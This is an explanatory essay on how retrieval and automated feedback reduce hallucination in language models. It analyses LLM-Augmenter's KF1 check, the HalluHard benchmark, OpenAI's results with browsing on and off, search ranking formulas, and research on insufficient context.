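The knowledge consolidator gathers evidence in three steps. Its retriever searches Wikipedia and might return a table of the Galaxy's transfers in 2013, which lists the players' former clubs but not what those clubs had won. An entity linker then connects names in the raw results to related pages. Finally, an evidence chainer discards irrelevant results and joins the rest into chains, one of which might link a row of the transfer table to a passage about the club in that row. The system needs such a chain because more than one player arrived that year, and the table alone doesn't show which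 one the question is about. LA Galaxy (2013) announced in January that the midfielder Juninho was joining permanently from São Paulo. According to LA Galaxy's profile of the goalkeeper Jaime Penedo, he signed in August after six seasons at Municipal, in Guatemala.

The prompt engine puts the instructions, the evidence and the conversation into one prompt. In the example, ChatGPT's draft names Penedo and credits his old club, C.S.D. Municipal, with the titles. Penedo did come from Municipal, but the evidence doesn't support the claim about the titles. The utility module, which checks drafts, scores this one, rejects it and writes a message about C.S.D. Municipal. The prompt engine adds the message to the prompt, and ChatGPT writes another draft. This repeats until a draft passes the check and the policy sends it to the user.

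In the main experiments, the policy was a set of hand-written rules. Peng and colleagues also trained a policy by reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, adjusts the policy's weights θ like this:

**θ ← θ + η × R × ∇ log π(a | s)**

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a when the working memory is in state s, R is the reward, and η sets the step size. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction to move the weights to make the chosen action more likely, and a larger reward produces a larger move. The reward was KF1, the word-overlap score. On a customer-service task, the trained policy overtook a random one after 600 dialogues and eventually reached a KF1 of about 37.5 out of 100. Access to ChatGPT was too limited for this experiment, so the researchers used T5-Base, a much smaller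 model.

A policy that learns when to search is useful because fetching the evidence every time gave the best KF1 but required the most retrieval. When ChatGPT decided whether to consult the evidence, it did so in only 24% of the examples, which still gave a much better KF1 than never consulting it.

### The check and the message

On the two dialogue tasks, the utility module computes the KF1 between the draft and the evidence. If the score is below a threshold, the program sends ChatGPT a fixed message: "The response is inconsistent with the knowledge. Please generate again?" The message in the Galaxy illustration mentions a particular club, but the fixed message doesn't identify which claim failed, and KF1 can't either because it is a single number for the whole draft.

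In one real exchange from the paper's customer-service task, a user asks whether the beer at The Nirala, an Indian restaurant, is good value. ChatGPT alone replies that it has no information on beer prices. LLM-Augmenter retrieves several reviews, which disagree about the price of the drinks, but ChatGPT's first draft again says it has no information. The draft fails the check, so the program sends ChatGPT the feedback message. ChatGPT then replies that some reviewers found the drinks well priced and others thought the restaurant overpriced, which is close to the human reference response.

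The second draft is more useful, but the first contained no false claim about the restaurant for the loop to remove. It was an abstention, which was a mistake because the reviews were in the prompt. A rise in KF1 can therefore come from fewer abstentions instead of fewer hallucinations. Suppose abstentions have an average KF1 of 15 and answers an average of 38. Turning one response in seven from an abstention into an answer would raise the overall average by 3.3 points, about what feedback added on this task, without correcting a single false statement. Pushing the model to answer could also do harm when the evidence doesn't contain the answer. "I don't know" shares hardly any words with a page of evidence, so a loop with a KF1 threshold will tend to reject it even when it is the right response.

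Peng and colleagues also tried self-criticism, in which ChatGPT writes the feedback on its own draft. These are the results on the customer-service task:

| Feedback | KF1 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 34.07 |
| Fixed message | 37.41 |
| Self-criticism | 37.10 |

The self-criticism contained more detailed suggestions, and Peng and colleagues speculate that it would help more on complex tasks. Here the extra detail made no visible difference. ChatGPT may not have needed it, or the detail may have improved the responses in ways that word overlap doesn't measure.

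### How much retrieval and feedback each added

The experiments covered three tasks. News Chat consists of conversations about the news, and Customer Service consists of questions like the one about the beer. Wiki QA uses a benchmark of about 40,000 short-answer questions, 87% of which require combining at least two pieces of information from Wikipedia's tables and passages. The score for the two dialogue tasks is KF1. The score for Wiki QA is F1, which has the same formula but compares the response with the correct answer instead of the evidence. All scores are out of 100.

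| Task | ChatGPT alone | With retrieval | With retrieval and feedback | Gain from retrieval | Further gain from feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News Chat (KF1) | 26.71 | 34.96 | 36.41 | 8.25 | 1.45 |
| Customer Service (KF1) | 31.33 | 34.07 | 37.41 | 2.74 | 3.34 |
| Wiki QA (F1) | 0.59 | 8.08 | 11.80 | 7.49 | 3.72 |

Retrieval accounts for most of the improvement on News Chat and Wiki QA, and feedback accounts for slightly more than half on Customer Service. The gains attributed to retrieval in the paper's text also include the effect of feedback, so the table is a better guide. The table's retrieval column doesn't completely isolate the effect of retrieval either, because only the dialogue prompts with evidence included an instruction for ChatGPT to answer "accurately".

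On Wiki QA, F1 depended heavily on how the program prepared the evidence. A standard retriever, which represents questions and passages as lists of numbers and looks for the closest match, brought F1 to only 2.38. Adding the linker and the chainer brought it to 8.08. Even with both, the five pieces of evidence contained the correct answer for only about half the questions.

The dialogue gains are small when counted in words. If a response has 30 words and its evidence has 50, a KF1 of 34.07 means they share about 13.6 words, and a KF1 of 37.41 means they share about 15. At these lengths, feedback on Customer Service added roughly one and a third shared words per response, which could correct a serious error or change nothing.

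#### Runs with ideal evidence

Peng and colleagues also ran the dialogue tasks with ideal evidence, the text that people had used to write the reference responses. With this evidence, feedback added 3.3 points on News Chat and 7.2 on Customer Service, more than twice as much as with retrieved evidence. Feedback may well be more useful when the prompt contains the right facts.

But the larger gains could also come from the way KF1 works. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) defined the score to compare a response with the knowledge that the human writer relied on. In the runs with ideal evidence, the checker has that same text, so the loop revises drafts to improve the score that the researchers report. With retrieved evidence, the checker's text can differ from the reference text, which makes the test less circular, and the gains were smaller. The experiment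 can't show how much of the difference comes from better evidence and how much from circularity.

#### The control for a second attempt

The paper's most informative comparison shows that extra attempts alone don't explain the gain from feedback. On Customer Service, a reranking version prompted ChatGPT twice and kept the response with the higher utility score, without sending any feedback, much like the resampling version in the test protocol above. It raised KF1 slightly but did significantly worse than the version that sent a message when a draft failed the check, even though it always used two attempts and the feedback version needed a second only after a failure.

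Another version sent feedback on every draft, regardless of its score. This also raised KF1, but less than checking the score first did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the message's general effect, because telling the model that its response is inconsistent with "the knowledge" strongly hints that it should use more of the knowledge. A better control would be to put that hint in the first prompt and measure how much of the gain from feedback remained.

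### Whether more overlap means fewer hallucinations

The atomic number of gold example showed that KF1 can rate a false sentence far above a true one. KF1 could still be a reasonable guide to groundedness in practice, and *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) tested this directly. Annotators read 544 answers by four models, including GPT-3.5, and judged whether the relevant passage, which the models had in their prompts, fully supported each answer. The researchers then measured how well the rankings from various automatic scores matched the annotators' judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

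| Score | Correlation with human judgments |
| --- | --- |
| KF1 | −0.10 |
| Share of the answer's words found in the passage | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.55 |

KF1 does badly because it also measures how much of the passage the answer covers, and a one-line answer can't cover a long passage, however faithful it is. The result may understate how well KF1 works for conversation, where responses are longer. The annotators also found 85% of the answers fully supported, which left few failures for testing any score. Still, the result gives little support for treating a rise of one or three points in KF1 as a fall in hallucination.

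Wiki QA should be the better test, because its reported scores compare the response with the correct answer. But while feedback raised recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response, from 14.77 to 33.87, it raised precision, the share of the response's words that belong to the correct answer, only from 7.06 to 8.93. The ratio of recall to precision, which roughly measures the response's length relative to the correct answer, went from about 2 to nearly 4, so feedback apparently made the responses much longer.

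The checker probably encouraged this. For Wiki QA, the utility module used recall against the evidence, so it favoured responses that repeated more of the evidence. A response that lists several players and their former clubs will often include the right player without identifying him as the answer. Low precision doesn't by itself mean an answer is wrong, since a correct answer in a full sentence also has low precision against a two-word reference. For that reason, recall matched human judgments of correctness better than F1 did (0.60 against 0.47) in the study with human annotators. Recall more than doubled on Wiki QA, and some of that is probably a real increase in correct answers. But the models in the annotation study weren't revising their answers to increase overlap, so their recall scores are easier to trust.

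Peng and colleagues don't report a count of false statements. They manually reviewed ChatGPT's unaided Wiki QA responses and found that most of the errors were hallucinated answers, while ChatGPT abstained in 17% of cases, but they give no matching breakdown after retrieval or after feedback. Microsoft's blog post about the system, *Check Your Facts and Try Again*, makes a more careful headline claim, that LLM-Augmenter improves ChatGPT's "groundedness in external knowledge". That is closer to what the team was trying to measure, although KF1 is also a weak measure of groundedness.

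### The human study

People also compared the full system with ChatGPT alone on 948 randomly chosen Customer Service examples. LLM-Augmenter won 45.07% of the comparisons on usefulness and ChatGPT won 34.07%, with the rest tied. On "humanness", which covers fluency and informativeness, the figures were 35.22% and 30.92%. Peng and colleagues report that both differences were statistically significant and call the preference strong. Excluding ties, LLM-Augmenter won 57% of the comparisons on usefulness and 53% on humanness, which is a modest lead. Microsoft presents the same results as improvements of 32.3% and 12.9%, which are relative increases in the share of wins. The second figure should be 13.9%.

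The annotators hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, was 0.15 for usefulness and 0.07 for humanness.

**α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance**

An alpha of 0.07 means that the annotators disagreed 93% as much as they would have by rating at random. Social scientists commonly discard data with an alpha below 0.667. However, random ratings wouldn't favour either system, so the low agreement doesn't mean the overall preference arose by chance, though it makes it hard to tell what the annotators were responding to.

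The human raters judged usefulness and humanness, not truth. ChatGPT alone had no access to the restaurant reviews, so a system that could read them should score higher on usefulness even if feedback contributed nothing. Peng and colleagues write in their limitations section that the paper has no human evaluation, presumably because they added the study later and forgot to update the text.

### A second team's test of the KF1 check

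Some better evidence for the check comes from a rival method. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification*, used LLM-Augmenter's KF1 check as a baseline and scored the final answers against the correct ones, so the checker's score and the reported score were different. They ran it on FLAN, a family of small open models, with passages from Wikipedia. These are the F1 scores on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries:

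| Model size (parameters) | No documents | Retrieval alone | Retrieval with KF1 check | Retrieval with Baek and colleagues' checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 million | 7.53 | 18.06 | 19.58 | 52.98 |
| 780 million | 11.09 | 18.61 | 28.53 | 56.80 |
| 3 billion | 16.89 | 19.03 | 31.00 | 67.43 |

The KF1 check improved on plain retrieval at every model size, by 1.5 points for the smallest model and 12 for the largest, and also on three other sets of questions. However, the systems with a checker could withhold an answer that kept failing the check, and the results tables don't show how many answers each system withheld. Part of the improvement may therefore come from declining questions the model would have got wrong.

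These gains and the correlation of −0.10 between KF1 and human judgments can both hold, because the two studies used the score differently. An answer that shares no words with the passage has very likely ignored it, and a threshold can catch that. Among answers that use the passage, a higher KF1 may mean only that the answer is longer. KF1 can therefore flag answers that ignore the passage inside a loop, even though its average is a poor measure of how grounded a system's responses are.

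Measuring word overlap between an answer and the retrieved passage doesn't catch errors that come from the passage itself. In one of Baek and colleagues' examples, the question was when Taylor Swift's first album came out. The retriever found a passage about *1989*, her fifth, and the model answered with that album's release date, October 27, 2014. Every word of the answer is in the passage. In another example, the question was about the angle of the Tower of Pisa, and the passage gave both the old angle, 5.5 degrees, and the current one, about 3.99. The model chose 5.5. Both numbers are in the passage, so word overlap can't be used to determine which one answers the question.

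This gap is serious because retrieval errors were the most common kind in Baek and colleagues' tests. On WebQSP, another set of questions, the largest model scored an F1 of 46.20 without retrieved documents. Adding Wikipedia passages lowered its score to 26.40. The KF1 check raised it to 41.21, which was still below the score without retrieval.

Baek and colleagues trained their own checker, a 250-million-parameter FLAN model, to decide whether the passage doesn't help, the passage helps but the answer isn't grounded in it, or neither problem applies. If the passage doesn't help, the program fetches another instead of asking for a new answer. When the researchers replaced this checker with ChatGPT, without training it for the job, the smallest model still scored 36.68 on Natural Questions, compared with 19.58 for the KF1 check. Much of the advantage therefore came without training a special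 checker, plausibly because the check covers the passage as well as the answer.

### Costs and later use

The main limitation Peng and colleagues acknowledge is speed, because the system often queries ChatGPT twice for one response. They suggest showing users the first draft immediately and telling them when a more accurate one is ready, so that impatient users can ignore the second. This would show everyone the unchecked draft, including the people who most need the check. They also point out that external sources could make a response less accurate, and they encourage users to check those sources. On Wiki QA, the system still performed noticeably worse than an earlier model that was fine-tuned for the task and used 50 pieces of evidence instead of five.

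The experiments show that a developer without access to a model's weights can make its responses follow retrieved text more closely, and that a one-line message after a failed check can improve responses more than generating two and keeping the better one. Both findings are from the early 2023 version of ChatGPT, which scored almost zero on Wiki QA without help.

Later papers tend to repeat the broader claim. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* lists LLM-Augmenter among methods that retrieve knowledge before generation and credits it with mitigating hallucination in GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It also attributes the improvement in answers to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, although the main ChatGPT results came from hand-written rules. *LLM Enhancer* (2025), which describes a later system for connecting models to external knowledge, presents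 LLM-Augmenter as a predecessor that grounds responses in evidence and revises them with automated feedback.

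## Retrieving evidence and how much error it removes

LLM-Augmenter's searches for Wiki QA often missed the answer, and a feedback message can't supply information missing from the evidence. How much error retrieval removes depends on both the search and the model that reads the results. Tests that ask one model the same questions with and without search measure the combined effect of the search and the model's reading. Their results range from a large drop in errors to no drop.

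### From a question to a cited answer

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, an artwork by Abir Karmakar. A program that uses retrieval would first turn this question into a search query. It can use the question unchanged or have the model shorten it, for example to "Abir Karmakar Surface 6 size". Rewriting matters most in conversation. If the user then asks "And which gallery shows it?", the program has to replace "it" with the title before searching.

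The program compares the query with passages of perhaps a few hundred words, which it has cut from the documents in advance. Keyword search scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. In BM25, the most common formula, the weight of a word is:

**weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))**

Here N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million passages, "Karmakar" might appear in three and "dimensions" in 50,000, which gives them weights of 12.6 and 3.0. The full formula also reduces the credit for repeated words and for long passages. Keyword search is good at finding names, but a passage that gives the height and width in centimetres without using the word "dimensions" gets no score for that word.

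Vector search can make that connection. An embedding model turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The program treats the lists as vectors q and p and measures the angle between them:

**similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)**

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. This method's weakness is the opposite of the first method's. A page about *Surface 5* might rank almost as high as the right page because the two texts are so alike.

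Many programs run both searches and merge the results. One simple method scores each passage 1/(60 + rank) on each list and adds the two scores. A passage ranked third on both lists scores 0.0317, while one ranked first on one list and tenth on the other scores 0.0307. A slower model, called a reranker, may then read the query alongside each of the top passages and reorder those passages.

Finally, the program puts the best passages into the model's input with the question and an instruction to cite the passage behind each claim. The model generates citations the same way it generates the rest of its text, so a citation can point to a passage that doesn't support the claim. The model may also receive too little text to answer the question. Fan and colleagues note that Serper, a service that supplies Google results, returns short snippets rather than whole pages. If the dimensions are in a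 table further down the page, the program has to open the page and, if it is a PDF, convert it to text.

### When to search

Searching once, before the model starts to write, is enough for the artwork question. It often fails when one search depends on the result of another, as in the LA Galaxy question. A program can instead search before every sentence or let the model decide when to search.

The amount of computation differs a lot because the model rereads its whole input at each step. Suppose a question has 100 tokens, each search returns 1,500 tokens of passages, and the answer has ten sentences of 30 tokens each.

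| Strategy | Searches | Tokens read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search once | 1 | 1,600 |
| Search before every sentence, keep only the latest passages | 10 | 17,350 |
| Search before every sentence, keep all the passages | 10 | 84,850 |
| Model decides, and searches three times | 3 | 9,400 |
| Model decides, and doesn't search | 0 | 100 |

These figures leave out the queries the model writes. Many services also charge less for text the model has already processed, so the most expensive strategy is closer in price to the others than the figures suggest. Each search still has to finish before the next step can start, so the user waits longer.

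Self-RAG, which Akari Asai and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to teach a model when to search. They trained open models on text containing special markers. One marker meant that the next part of the text needed evidence, and others rated whether a passage was relevant and whether it supported what the model had written. The trained model produces these markers itself. When the probability of the "needs evidence" marker passes a threshold, the program fetches several passages, the model writes a continuation from each, and the program keeps the one with the best ratings. A developer can lower the threshold to get more searches, but writing several continuations each time takes extra computation.

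Current search agents don't need such markers. The developer describes a search tool in the prompt, and the model writes a search request whenever it chooses, reads the results, opens pages, and searches again or answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training models to browse in this way. OpenAI also trained them to make fewer errors when answering from parametric knowledge, since many developers' programs call them without a browsing tool.

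This freedom saves money on easy questions, but the model can skip a search it needs. Newer models have had far more training in tool use than the version of ChatGPT that Peng and colleagues tested. It is less clear whether they can tell which questions need a search, and the evidence on obscure facts below is relevant to this.

### HalluHard, a test with and without search

Fan and colleagues released HalluHard in February 2026, arguing that older tests had become too easy for models with search. The test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. The papers date from 2023 or earlier, so that the models could have seen them in training.

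In each conversation, the model answers a question, and a second model plays the user and asks a follow-up after each of the first two answers, for three answers in total. Every user message includes an instruction to cite sources within the text. For law, research and medicine, the researchers used 100 of the questions in each subject and sampled five claims from each answer, for a total of up to 1,500 claims per subject for each model. The hallucination rate is the share of those claims that fail the check. For programming, it is the share of 600 responses that contain at least one invented package, function or argument.

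These are the results for the two models that the researchers ran both ways, in percent:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
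| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search cut the average hallucination rate by half for Opus and by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Without search, the average was 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested, and 60.0% for Opus, the largest. Search lowered Opus's rate by 29.8 points, more than the 19.5-point difference between the two models.

The averages are rough because they combine a share of claims with a share of whole responses. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the evidence, since a model that searches does more work before answering, and the test had no version that did the same amount of work without searching. Each model used its developer's own search service, so the gap between Opus and GPT-5.2-thinking may partly reflect differences in the quality of those services.

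#### What the judge counts

HalluHard measures groundedness. A claim fails if the judge can't verify the cited source or if the source doesn't fully support what the model attributed to it. Under the instructions for legal questions, a wrong year or page number in the citation is enough for a claim to fail, so a correct statement of the law can count as a hallucination. A false statement with no citation doesn't count as one, because the judge only extracts claims that come with a source.

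This makes the test especially hard for a model without search, which has to recall page numbers and titles from its weights, while a model with search can copy them from the results. So part of the improvement is better citations for things the model already had right, and the table probably overstates the fall in false statements. Sampling five claims also doesn't measure completeness, so search could have made the answers cover less without affecting the score.

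The judge is a search agent. For each claim, a model writes a query, receives five results, and decides whether it has enough evidence or should search again, up to five times. At each step, the program can open about two web pages and one PDF. It cuts the texts into blocks and uses vector search to pick the most relevant ones, up to roughly 1,500 words. A model then reads these blocks and decides whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, another model with a search tool takes over. SAFE, the earlier checker from Wei and colleagues, runs a fixed number of searches and reads only snippets.

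To test the judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers, which took them around ten hours.

| Comparison | Agreement on the source | Agreement on the content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the students' consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |

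HalluHard's judge did best on content, but its lead over SAFE is only about seven claims, all of them about research papers. The judge also reads whole documents, so the result doesn't show how much the flexible number of searches contributed. It took about as long as the OpenAI model with search and cost about a third as much. The Serper searches for all ten answers cost $0.11, and the rest paid for the model that plans the searches and reads the results. In an agent loop, reading is likely to cost more than searching.

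A judge that is wrong about content 12% of the time would report some failures even for a perfect system. The researchers don't report whether it misjudges good and bad claims at the same rate. If it does, a measured failure rate of 29.5% would correspond to a true rate of about 23%, and 83.9% to about 95%. Such mistakes would make the benefit of search look smaller than it is.

#### Wrong sources and misreported sources

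Fan and colleagues report separate failure rates for sources and content on the research questions. With search, the share of Opus's claims that cited a wrong or nonexistent source fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that failed the content check fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, source failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and content failures from 73.8% to 51.6%.

The two kinds of failure overlap, because a claim with an invented source usually fails the content check as well. Subtracting the source failures from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source and misreport it:

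| Model | Wrong source | Real source, misreported | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.2-thinking's improvement came from citing the right source. The share of all its claims that misreported a real source hardly changed, even though it cited many more real sources. It did get somewhat better at using sources, since the share of claims with a correct source that misreported it fell from 66% to 49%. For Opus, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

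Fan and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. The judge could read PDFs, so it caught mistakes about passages the models hadn't read. GPT-5.2-thinking also cited more research papers, while Opus cited more encyclopedic sources, which are easier to read and summarise correctly. If this explanation is right, Opus did better partly because it cited easier sources, and a reader who wanted the original research might not count this as an improvement.

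Such mistakes can be small. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the right paper. The SimpleQA paper emphasises that the reference answers should not change over time. Someone who checked only whether the cited paper exists would have accepted the claim.

#### Where search made no difference

With search, the hallucination rate rose by 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases and by 3.3 points for Opus on programming. A simple 95% confidence interval for the change on legal cases, based on roughly 1,470 claims in each run, is about −1 to 5.5 points. For programming, based on 600 responses, it is about −2 to 8 points. Neither result is good evidence that search does harm, but both make a large benefit unlikely.

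The legal result also depends on the baseline model's reasoning effort. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The comparison with search uses the medium setting, which had the highest rate. More effort also led to longer answers with more sources, which creates more chances to make a mistake. A developer choosing between a search tool and more reasoning for legal questions would have to test both, but based on these numbers, more reasoning seems more likely to help.

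In programming, 13 of the 20 extra faulty responses from Opus were in Elixir, a less widely used language. GPT-5.2-thinking improved in all four languages, and its rate in Elixir fell from 35% to 18%. Because the two models got opposite results with access to the same web, programming questions themselves don't seem to be the obstacle. The paper doesn't explain why Opus failed to benefit.

#### Later turns

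In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates tended to rise over the three answers. Each new answer builds on the whole conversation, including the model's earlier mistakes. Fan and colleagues counted how many of the incorrect references in the first answer to a research question reappeared later. Without search, the count was 34 of 166 (20%) for GPT-5.2 without reasoning and 10 of 256 (4%) for Opus 4.5. Most of the incorrect references did not reappear, so repeating earlier mistakes can't be the only cause of the rise. Later questions may also ask for finer detail.

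In programming, the rate fell over time because conversations started with requests to build something and narrowed to fixing a single function, which gave the model less opportunity to make things up. Whether the rate rises or falls therefore depends on what the user asks next as well as on how long the conversation has lasted.

### OpenAI's results with browsing on and off

In August 2025, OpenAI tested its models with and without web browsing, using questions from two older benchmarks. In LongFact, which Wei and colleagues built, models write detailed answers about concepts (LongFact-Concepts) or about particular people, places and things (LongFact-Objects). In FActScore, they write biographies. OpenAI o3 graded the answers by listing the factual claims in each one and checking them in batches of ten with a browsing tool. The score is the share of claims with an error, so it measures factual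 error more closely than HalluHard's score does.

OpenAI's chart for browsing disabled and its chart for browsing enabled give these error rates:

| Model | LongFact-Concepts, off → on | LongFact-Objects, off → on | FActScore, off → on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
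| OpenAI o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Browsing removed 73% of gpt-5-thinking's errors in biographies, 76% of o3's and 86% of o4-mini's. On concepts, it removed 36% of gpt-5-thinking's errors and 24% of o3's, but o4-mini's error rate went up.

Improving the model mattered about as much as adding browsing. Gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors in biographies without browsing than o3 did with it, and browsing lowered gpt-5-thinking's error rate further.

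Rates near 1% are hard to measure. OpenAI checked a similar grader on real ChatGPT conversations and found that people agreed with it on 75% of claims. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI staff concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. Even so, a grader with that level of disagreement is too unreliable to show whether a rate is 0.7% or 1.1%. The grader also came from the same company as the models and, like them, searched the web for evidence, so a false statement on a popular page could cause errors in both.

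Short questions show a larger effect. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly, according to OpenAI. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for the same model with search, so at most 4.9% of its answers were wrong. An estimated 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are themselves wrong, so a better system could gain almost nothing. The two scores come from separate tests, but a gap of 40 points is too large for differences in set-up to explain.

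With the same kind of tool, gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 1% in biographies, while the later GPT-5.2-thinking had a hallucination rate of 38% on HalluHard. The biographies are of people the web covers, and their claims only have to be true, whereas HalluHard asks for fine details from particular documents and requires each claim to match its source. Developers can expect a rate closer to 1% if their users want quick facts, and closer to 38% if they want cited literature reviews.

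### Obscure and well-documented facts

A model has few errors to remove on subjects that appear all over its training text. Suppose it answers every question and is right with probability p without search. Let r be the chance that search turns a wrong answer into a right one, and h the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Then:

**errors removed = (1 − p) × r − p × h**

If search corrects 80% of the model's wrong answers (r) and makes 2% of its right answers wrong (h), its benefit depends on how often the model was already right. For obscure facts that the model gets right 60% of the time, search removes 32 errors per 100 questions and adds 1.2, a net reduction of 30.8. For familiar facts that it gets right 98% of the time, search removes 1.6 errors per 100 questions and adds about 2, so the answers get slightly worse. The rise in o4-mini's error rate on concepts, from 2.3%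 to 3.1%, could be an example of this or just noise.

OpenAI's numbers fit the pattern well. Without browsing, o3's error rate was four times as high on biographies, some of which are of obscure people, as on concepts. With browsing, its error rates on the three sets of questions were all between 4.5% and 5.7%, and gpt-5-thinking's were between 0.7% and 1.0%. Browsing nearly eliminated the gap between less familiar subjects and the rest, so most of the remaining errors must have had another cause, such as misreading a page or picking the wrong one.

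HalluHard only partly fits this pattern. Search helped most on research papers and medical guidelines, where the models did worst without it, and it helped GPT-5.2-thinking least on legal cases, where that model already did fairly well. In programming, the models generally did best in Python, the best documented of the four languages, yet GPT-5.2-thinking gained slightly more from search there than in Elixir. Its hallucination rate in Python fell from 30% to 11%. Search can only remove errors the model would otherwise make, and the model also has to find the right page and use it.

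#### Knowing when a fact is obscure

The formula also implies that a model that decides when to search should do so whenever p is below r/(r + h), which is 97.6% in the example, ignoring the time and money that searching takes. A model that searches only when its confidence is low will search too rarely, because in the example searching reduces error even when p is 95%. The model also has to estimate p, and its estimate may be worst for obscure facts.

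Fan and colleagues tested this indirectly with 350 short questions, asked without search. Some were about real but obscure things, such as Karmakar's artwork or a paper with six citations, and others were about invented things, such as a peak called Mount Everbriar. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented things but tended to give wrong answers about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model can recognise when a name is missing from its training text, but that an obscure name appears there just often enough to prompt a guess.

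If a model used the same sense of familiarity to decide when to search, it would look up Mount Everbriar, where there is nothing to find, and answer the question about *Surface 6* from memory. Reasoning may reduce the problem. GPT-5.2-thinking declined to answer significantly more often than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, especially on the obscure items, but this was not true of DeepSeek's models. A developer who expects many questions about obscure things can have the program search every time instead of relying on the model's judgment. In the cost example above, a single search adds 1,500 tokens of reading, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer matters.

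### Newer models

All the models in these comparisons date from 2025. As newer models store more facts more reliably, search should become less useful for common knowledge, and its remaining benefit should come increasingly from obscure, recent or very detailed facts.

The headline figures for newer models don't measure how much error retrieval removes. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the company had changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours and later restored the originals. A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the program around it and the particular run. A difference of a few points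 can double or halve a rate as low as 4.2%.

Even the restored figures compare one model with another, so they can't show the effect of search on either. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the technical documentation gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits the number of test items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, so comparing them with the 2025 numbers is risky.

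The AA-Omniscience scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, come from runs without search, so on their own they can't show how much search helps. Google's FACTS benchmark includes a search test that uses the Brave search engine. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an article from a network of journalists and technologists, reports that search tools help on this benchmark, but notes that Google created it and that a Google model led the ranking. However, the benchmark keeps some questions private and accepts models from other developers.

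## When the evidence is missing, wrong or not followed

Even with search, models made some errors in every test described so far, and an overall error rate doesn't show what caused them. The retrieved passages may lack the answer or contradict one another. A source may be false, sometimes because someone planted it for chatbots to find. The model may also abandon a correct answer for a wrong one in a retrieved passage, or misread good evidence. These failures need different remedies, and most of the remedies researchers have tested work only partly.

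### Passages without the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient for a question if a reader could give a plausible answer from them alone, even a false one. If the question is gold's atomic number, a page that wrongly gives it as 78 is sufficient, while a page about gold mining probably isn't. A program can assign this label while the user waits because it doesn't need to know the right answer. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels 93% of the time.

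The researchers then had a model grade answers as correct, abstaining or hallucinated, and compared the results for sufficient and insufficient passages. Large models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did well when the passages were sufficient. When the passages were insufficient, these models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller open models often failed even with sufficient passages.

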